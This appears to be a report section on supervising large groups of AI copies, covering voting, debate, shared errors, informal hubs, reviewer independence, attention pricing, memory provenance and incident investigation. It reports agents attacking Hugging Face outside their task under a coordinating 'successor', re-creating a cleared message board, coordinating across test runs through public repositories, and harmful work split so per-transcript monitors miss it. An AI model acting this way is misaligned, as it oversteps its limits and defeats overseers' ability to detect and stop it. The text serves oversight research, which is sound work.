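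A majority vote among copies of a model can score lower than a single copy. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) took a majority vote over three runs of one Gemini model. The vote scored 77.4, compared with 78.5 for an ordinary single run and 80.2 for the best of the three. The runs tended to misread a scene in the same way, for example by counting one person twice across two shots, so voting did not remove the error.

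Giving copies different material can make their mistakes less alike. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), one model classified speakers at city council meetings using three forms of input. Between 24 and 30% of each method's errors were unique to it, and a majority vote of the three was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any single method. Copies of one model can therefore provide partly separate checks if they receive the same problem in different forms.

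Weighting the votes by confidence did not do reliably better than a plain majority in any of the 280 combinations of method, model and question set that Althoubi tested. The weighting does not help if the copies are as sure of a shared mistake as they are of a right answer.

### When debate helps

In a debate, each copy first answers alone, then reads the others' answers and reasoning, and may revise its own answer. A vote counts only answers, so one copy that found an error loses to ten that missed it. In a debate, that copy can point to the faulty step and the others can check it. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* cites earlier work in which debate between two agents substantially improved factual accuracy.

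When copies hold different evidence, debate can also let them combine it, which a vote on their first answers cannot do. The HiddenBench puzzles, for example, required copies to pool their clues.

The benefit of debate depends on copies being persuaded by reasons rather than by how many others disagree. If ten copies abandon a correct answer because most of the others disagree, debate spreads the majority's mistake. Even when debate works, the final answers are no longer separate pieces of evidence. Eleven copies that all accept one argument provide little more support than the argument itself, unless some of them checked it in a way that could have shown it to be wrong.

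An outside check can improve accuracy far more than either method. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but counting votes did not always identify the right answer. When a proof checker or a test can identify a correct mathematical proof or program, one correct copy is enough, however many others disagree.

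## What this means for human oversight

No test as conclusive as a proof checker exists for much of what a supervisor has to judge, such as whether a group of copies is still doing its assigned job. That supervision would be manageable under three assumptions: that spreading work over many copies also spreads power, that checking each copy separately is enough, and that review by further copies adds an independent check.

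### Spreading work and spreading power

The number of copies is a poor guide to how concentrated power is. Thousands of copies can share a job without any one of them having much influence. In the groups of 512 agents that Venkatesh and Cui studied, contributions were about as concentrated as if 328 agents had contributed equally. But a star-shaped group of any size gives one copy more than a third of the influence, and in July 2026 one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on a board with hundreds of members.

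Unequal influence matters most for spot checks. Wijk and colleagues identified 11 main coordinators of the July attack among roughly 1,200 agents. A supervisor who read 30 transcripts at random would have had about a 24% chance of seeing one from a main coordinator, and would have needed to read about 285 for a 95% chance.

Random checks can still find a hub through its effects on other copies. In the investigators' small sample of July agents, 30% had at some point received work that originated with the successor. At that rate, a random sample of ten will include at least one recipient 97% of the time. The supervisor then has to trace the assignment back to its source. Random sampling fails mainly when the supervisor checks only whether the sampled copy behaved well.

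### Checking copies one at a time

A group of copies can fail even when each copy behaves acceptably. In the payment module example, every copy acted fairly reasonably, but the group still ruled out the true cause of the crash. Anthropic saw a simpler failure when it asked agents to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity. Agents that had no other way to coordinate wrote programs that requested a slot up to 30 times a second. One such program would probably have done little harm, but in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

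People can also hide a harmful task by splitting it among agents so that each piece looks harmless. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had done this with a spying campaign, using several Claude agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation cites work by Makins and colleagues in which monitors that read one agent's record at a time failed to catch attacks of this kind. It also cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents can be corrigible (meaning that people can correct or stop them) individually but not as a group. This could happen if every copy stops when told to but the others have instructions to pick up its unfinished work, so the job continues even as a person stops one copy after another.

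The foundation quotes a warning from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) that groups of agents could develop "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual".

The July incident is weaker evidence against separate checks than it may seem, because OpenAI had deliberately turned off its monitoring systems for those evaluations, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation. Agents also acknowledged in their private reasoning that the attack was outside their task, so a monitor reading one transcript at a time might well have flagged hundreds. A person would still have had to connect those cases to see that they were one organised effort.

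### Review by further copies

Extra reviewers help much less when they share blind spots. Suppose there are two groups of reviewers, and each reviewer misses 30% of errors. In the first group, the misses are independent. In the second, a quarter of all errors come from a misconception in the weights and no copy ever catches them, while each reviewer misses about 7% of the rest, which also makes 30% overall.

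| Number of reviewers | Errors that survive if misses are independent | Errors that survive if no copy can see a quarter of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 25% |
| 3 | 3% | 25% |

A supervisor who tested a single reviewer would get the same result for both groups and might wrongly expect three reviewers to catch nearly everything. Copies of one model share many of their errors, so the right-hand column probably describes them more accurately.

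Additional copies are more useful for catching a mistake that began with one copy. A reviewing copy that has never opened the shared memory hasn't seen the false note about the payment module, so it may test the current version of the program and find the fault. It loses this advantage if it starts from the group's overview. The supervisor can therefore make the review more useful by giving that copy the original files and withholding the group's conclusion.

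Review also works better when the reviewer can test a claim instead of only reading it. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects and review each other's findings. A separate arbiter agent decided whether each finding was valid and new. An arbiter can compare a reported flaw with the code, which is better evidence than another copy's opinion. The team found 266 flaws, but Anthropic compared it only with agents working alone, not with a team that had no arbiter, so it isn't clear how much the review contributed.

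### A hub that makes supervision easier

Suppose 100 copies are moving a company's customer records to a new database. One copy coordinates the work, and the software deletes records only on that copy's order, after a one-hour delay. The copies write 5 million tokens an hour, more than anyone could read. The coordinator's orders make up only 10,000 of those tokens, which a person could read in about half an hour.

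At two o'clock the coordinator orders several thousand accounts deleted as duplicates. The supervisor sees that the list includes married couples who share an address, and pauses the coordinator. Nothing is deleted, because no other copy can order a deletion. The supervisor then finds the faulty rule for spotting duplicates in the coordinator's context, corrects it and lets the work continue. If 40 copies had each been free to delete records, the supervisor would have had to find and stop 40 separate decisions within the hour.

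Some working systems already have a hub of this kind. Anthropic describes a multi-agent research tool in which sub-agents explore different aspects of a question in their own contexts, then condense what they find for a lead agent. A supervisor can audit everything that reached the lead agent, but still has to sample the sub-agents' work to find facts they left out of their summaries.

### A hub that makes supervision harder

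Now suppose the same 100 copies have no coordinator. Copy R writes a short script for converting dates and puts it in the shared folder, and 60 other copies use it because it saves them time. The old records have the day first. R's script reads the month first whenever that gives a valid date, so it turns 3 April into 4 March but leaves 25 April alone. It gets about 36% of the days in the year wrong. The wrong dates are all valid, so they pass every automatic check.

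R gave no orders and exchanged few messages, and the project plan doesn't mark it as important. A supervisor who notices the wrong dates in one table might restart the copy that produced it, but the replacement would find the same script and repeat the error. Removing R would not help, since its run has already ended. Deleting the script may not be enough either, because copy T has published a faster version with the same date rule, and the others switch to that one.

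The July investigators had trouble recognising an informal hub even with the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues first took "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages for a stage of some group project. They learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name, usually the successor's.

Hubs and their channels can also re-form after removal. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that OpenAI cleared the agents' original message board without noticing what it was, and that the agents eventually set it up again. Removing the best-connected agent from a heavy-tailed network can also leave another, somewhat smaller hub. In the earlier power-law example with 1,000 agents, the best-connected agent has about 320 links and the next one about 220.

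Whether a hub helps or hinders oversight therefore depends largely on whether people know which copy it is and whether the software stops other copies from taking over its powers. The database coordinator meets both conditions, and R meets neither.

### Mapping who interacts with whom

To find informal hubs, an operator can log which copies message each other and, better still, what each copy reads. In the database example, R would look unimportant in a message log, but a log of opened files would show 60 copies using its script.

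Such logs are much easier to collect than to interpret. Wijk and colleagues worked from about 1.2 million entries on the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts. They used roughly $400,000 in credits that OpenAI provided free for running its models. That is around $300 per transcript, although the sum also covered experiments unrelated to mapping. An operator could avoid much of this reconstruction by recording sources and readers during the run.

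A map also has to include the right agents. *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (Schneider, 2024) argues that this may become impossible for what Schneider and Kyle Kilian call megasystems, which could form when AI services from many companies interact over the internet. One app can be part of several networks at once, so even specialists may be unable to tell where a network begins and ends. Schneider calls this the "network identification problem". Companies test their own products, which she compares to "focusing on a single bird to explain flocking behavior". No company or government has authority over the whole megasystem.

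Schneider makes a philosophical argument about what could happen. She supports it with a few examples, such as agents that learned to hoard objects in a game of hide-and-seek, but not with measurements of an actual megasystem. A collective of copies inside one company should be easier to oversee, because the company knows which instances it started and can shut them all down.

Links between copies may run outside the company's own systems. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs. A map of internal messages would not include those links. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for the Australian government that deals with agents deployed across organisational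 boundaries.

### Rerunning the task without one copy

A map shows which copies could have influenced which others. To test whether a copy influenced the others, an operator can remove it or alter one of its messages, run the task again and compare the results.

An operator can learn different things about a copy's influence by removing the copy than by altering its message. If the operator removes copy R, another copy may write a good or bad date script instead, so the result depends on how replaceable R was. If the operator corrects only the one faulty line in R's script, any change in the result must come from that line or from chance.

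The method requires many runs because results vary by chance. Suppose a group fails half the time, and the operator wants to know whether it would fail only 30% of the time without a certain copy. The operator would need about 90 runs with the copy and 90 without it, by a standard calculation. Testing each of 1,000 copies this way would take more than 90,000 runs. Even one extra run of something as large as OpenAI's mathematics project would be a serious expense.

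This test takes less computing if an operator uses the map to draw up a shortlist and restarts from a saved point just before the message in question. But short reruns capture only the early effects, and a note in shared memory may do most of its damage much later. Liu and colleagues ran a small version of this test when they compared groups with and without a wrong hub, using at most 24 copies and puzzles that take a few rounds.

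### Evening out attention

An operator can limit how much attention any copy receives instead of looking for hubs. Liu and colleagues propose a pricing rule in which every source has a price that starts at 1. When the software decides whose messages a copy will see, it divides each source's weight by its price. After each round, it multiplies each source's price by the attention that source just received, scaled so that the average is 1.

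Suppose ten copies each give half of their attention to a hub and divide the other half equally among the nine ordinary copies. The hub receives 5 units of attention and each ordinary copy about 0.56, and these amounts become their new prices. The hub had nine times the weight of an ordinary copy and now has nine times the price, so in the next round every copy gets 10% of the attention. One update is enough because all the copies divide their attention in the same way. When their sources differ, the prices take several rounds to settle.

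Liu and colleagues tested the rule with a wrong source at the hub and narrow attention, so that each copy saw only a few messages. Over the rounds of discussion, accuracy rose from 10% to 61% in HiddenBench, the puzzles in which copies must pool their clues, but only from 5% to 18% in Werewolf. Liu and colleagues attribute part of the difference to Werewolf being shorter, which left less time for the prices to adjust. But even when the software repeated the updates in every round until attention was balanced, Werewolf groups succeeded only 24% of the time.

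Letting the copies read more worked better than pricing. Without pricing, going from narrow to wide attention raised accuracy by 64 percentage points in HiddenBench and 61 in Werewolf. Pricing stops the copies from all reading the same source, but each copy probably still read too few messages to collect all the alibis. So pricing seems most useful when the material doesn't fit in the copies' contexts and the software has to choose what to leave out.

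The rule needs little computing power, but it requires the operator to control what every copy reads, which would be hard on a board where copies do their own searches.

Evening out attention among the copies also reduces the influence of a hub that is right. In the earlier example of ten copies estimating a number of files, suppose the hub starts with the correct figure of 50 and the other nine start at 78. The group settles on 68 with the hub's usual weight and on about 75 with equal weights. An operator who evens out attention protects the group against a mistaken hub but loses some of the benefit of a well-informed one, usually without knowing which kind the group has.

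### Merging results before they pile up

Venkatesh and Cui propose a remedy for a different problem. As their groups gained agents, the merging of results did not keep up with the growth in delegated tasks and contradictions. Their rule, Deficit-Triggered Integration, tracks each claim and everything derived from it. When new branches get too far ahead of merges, the software prompts the agents to combine what they have.

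Venkatesh and Cui report that the rule raised task success across the layouts and tasks they tried, most where merging had fallen furthest behind. The rule isn't designed to make contributions more equal, and it leaves large discussions in place by design. Venkatesh and Cui measured task success, but not whether people could follow the group's work more easily.

Each merge would at least give a supervisor a shorter text to read. But the copy that writes it has the same power as the copy that condensed 300 notes into an overview, and can make the same mistake of turning "probably fine" into "ruled out". Merging also uses tokens, since somebody has to read all the branches, and a rule that triggers merges too early could cut off a line of work that was about to succeed.

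### Rules for shared memory

Each entry in a shared memory could include its provenance: which copy wrote it, whether that copy observed the fact itself or took it from another entry, and which test or file supports it. With this record, copy P in the payment example could have seen that a whole page of agreeing notes depended on one test of an old version. Anyone who corrected that test could also have found the notes based on it.

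The record helps only if readers use it, and an experiment by Anthropic suggests that newer models can. An agent made a series of decisions based on reports from four scripted peers, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so it could notice contradictions and work out which peer was lying. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept making the right decision about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. An agent can learn this way only if its sources persist, because a copy that posts once and disappears has no track record.

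An operator might limit what copies can add to shared memory by capping the number of entries per copy, or by keeping drafts apart from a library that accepts only tested results. The false proofs in the Google DeepMind experiment showed that such a library also needs a way to challenge and withdraw entries it has already accepted.

None of the studies described here tests either measure on large groups of copies. Provenance makes every entry longer, which leaves less room in each reader's context. Limits on writing will sometimes hold back a correct warning. Rules for the official memory don't apply to an unofficial one, such as the software store that agents turned into a message board in July.

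### Reviewers built on other models

The Cooperative AI Foundation recommends that monitors always be different models from the agents they watch, and ideally come from different model families. It says that companies usually use a different model but rarely one from a different family. It worries that something in a shared working environment, such as a text that many copies read, could mislead every copy of a model at once, and that a monitor from the same family might be misled too.

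The foundation does not report a test of this advice. Studies of shared errors suggest it should help, but only to a degree, since Kohli's panel of nine different models was equivalent to about two independent votes. A company may also have to let a competitor's model read its confidential work, or use a weaker model that it can run itself, which may miss what a stronger one would catch.

Adding reviewers during training can backfire. The foundation warns that if the training rewards a behaviour and a reviewer penalises it, models have a reason to learn subtler versions of it instead of giving it up. A different reviewer doesn't remove that incentive, so developers would have to change what the training rewards.

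### A fixed place for human decisions

People cannot read everything that a large group of copies does. In August 2026, only about one in 4.5 million of the agent decisions that Anthropic's monitoring software examined reached a person. Reviewing the copies' actions afterwards may be too slow. At least a week passed between the first misbehaviour in July and OpenAI's discovery that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

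The alternative is to decide in advance which actions need a person's approval, whatever the copies have agreed. Deleting records, spending money and using new login credentials are good candidates, because people can't easily undo the results. Someone who needs five minutes for each request can review about 96 in an eight-hour day, so the list has to be short. The copies also lose time while they wait, and a person who approves nearly everything may stop reading the requests carefully.

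The person can decide well only if the request includes the relevant facts. In the example of the slow payment service, if the well-connected copy F writes the request, the person may learn about the fault log but not about the security alert. The request form could require a search of the shared memory for contrary evidence, or let any copy attach an objection, so that F does not control what the person sees.

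Copies sometimes look for a human, but a fixed place for decisions is useful only if someone is monitoring it. In Anthropic's test in which three instances fought over one server, many of those that reached a truce also asked for a person to step in. In the DeepMind experiment, agents sent their complaints to an address that nobody was reading.

### Investigating what went wrong

After stopping a group of copies, overseers still need to find out why it misbehaved, because the right remedy depends on the cause. The Alignment Forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* considers a model that takes a destructive action. If the model was confused, blocking such actions until a user approves them may be enough. If it meant to act against its developer, the developer needs stronger and more expensive protections. The action alone doesn't show which explanation is correct, so the post calls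 for follow-up investigations and names this field "model forensics".

When a group of copies causes trouble, the investigator also has to find out whether the copies misled each other or would each have done the same alone. If one copy's false note caused the trouble, better records of where notes came from might prevent a repeat. If every copy already had the same tendency, removing the note or the hub would change little.

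METR wants companies to keep systematic records of incidents and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR's questions for investigators include whether instances of a model colluded, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the planned remedy would address the cause. To answer them, researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. They might also train models without part of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

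The August investigation of the July incident was much narrower. The agreement between Wijk and colleagues and OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether the planned fixes would work. The investigators could describe how the successor handed out work and how other agents accepted it, but not why those agents were ready to accept it. If training caused that readiness, stopping one group's coordinators would leave the next group just as ready to follow new ones.
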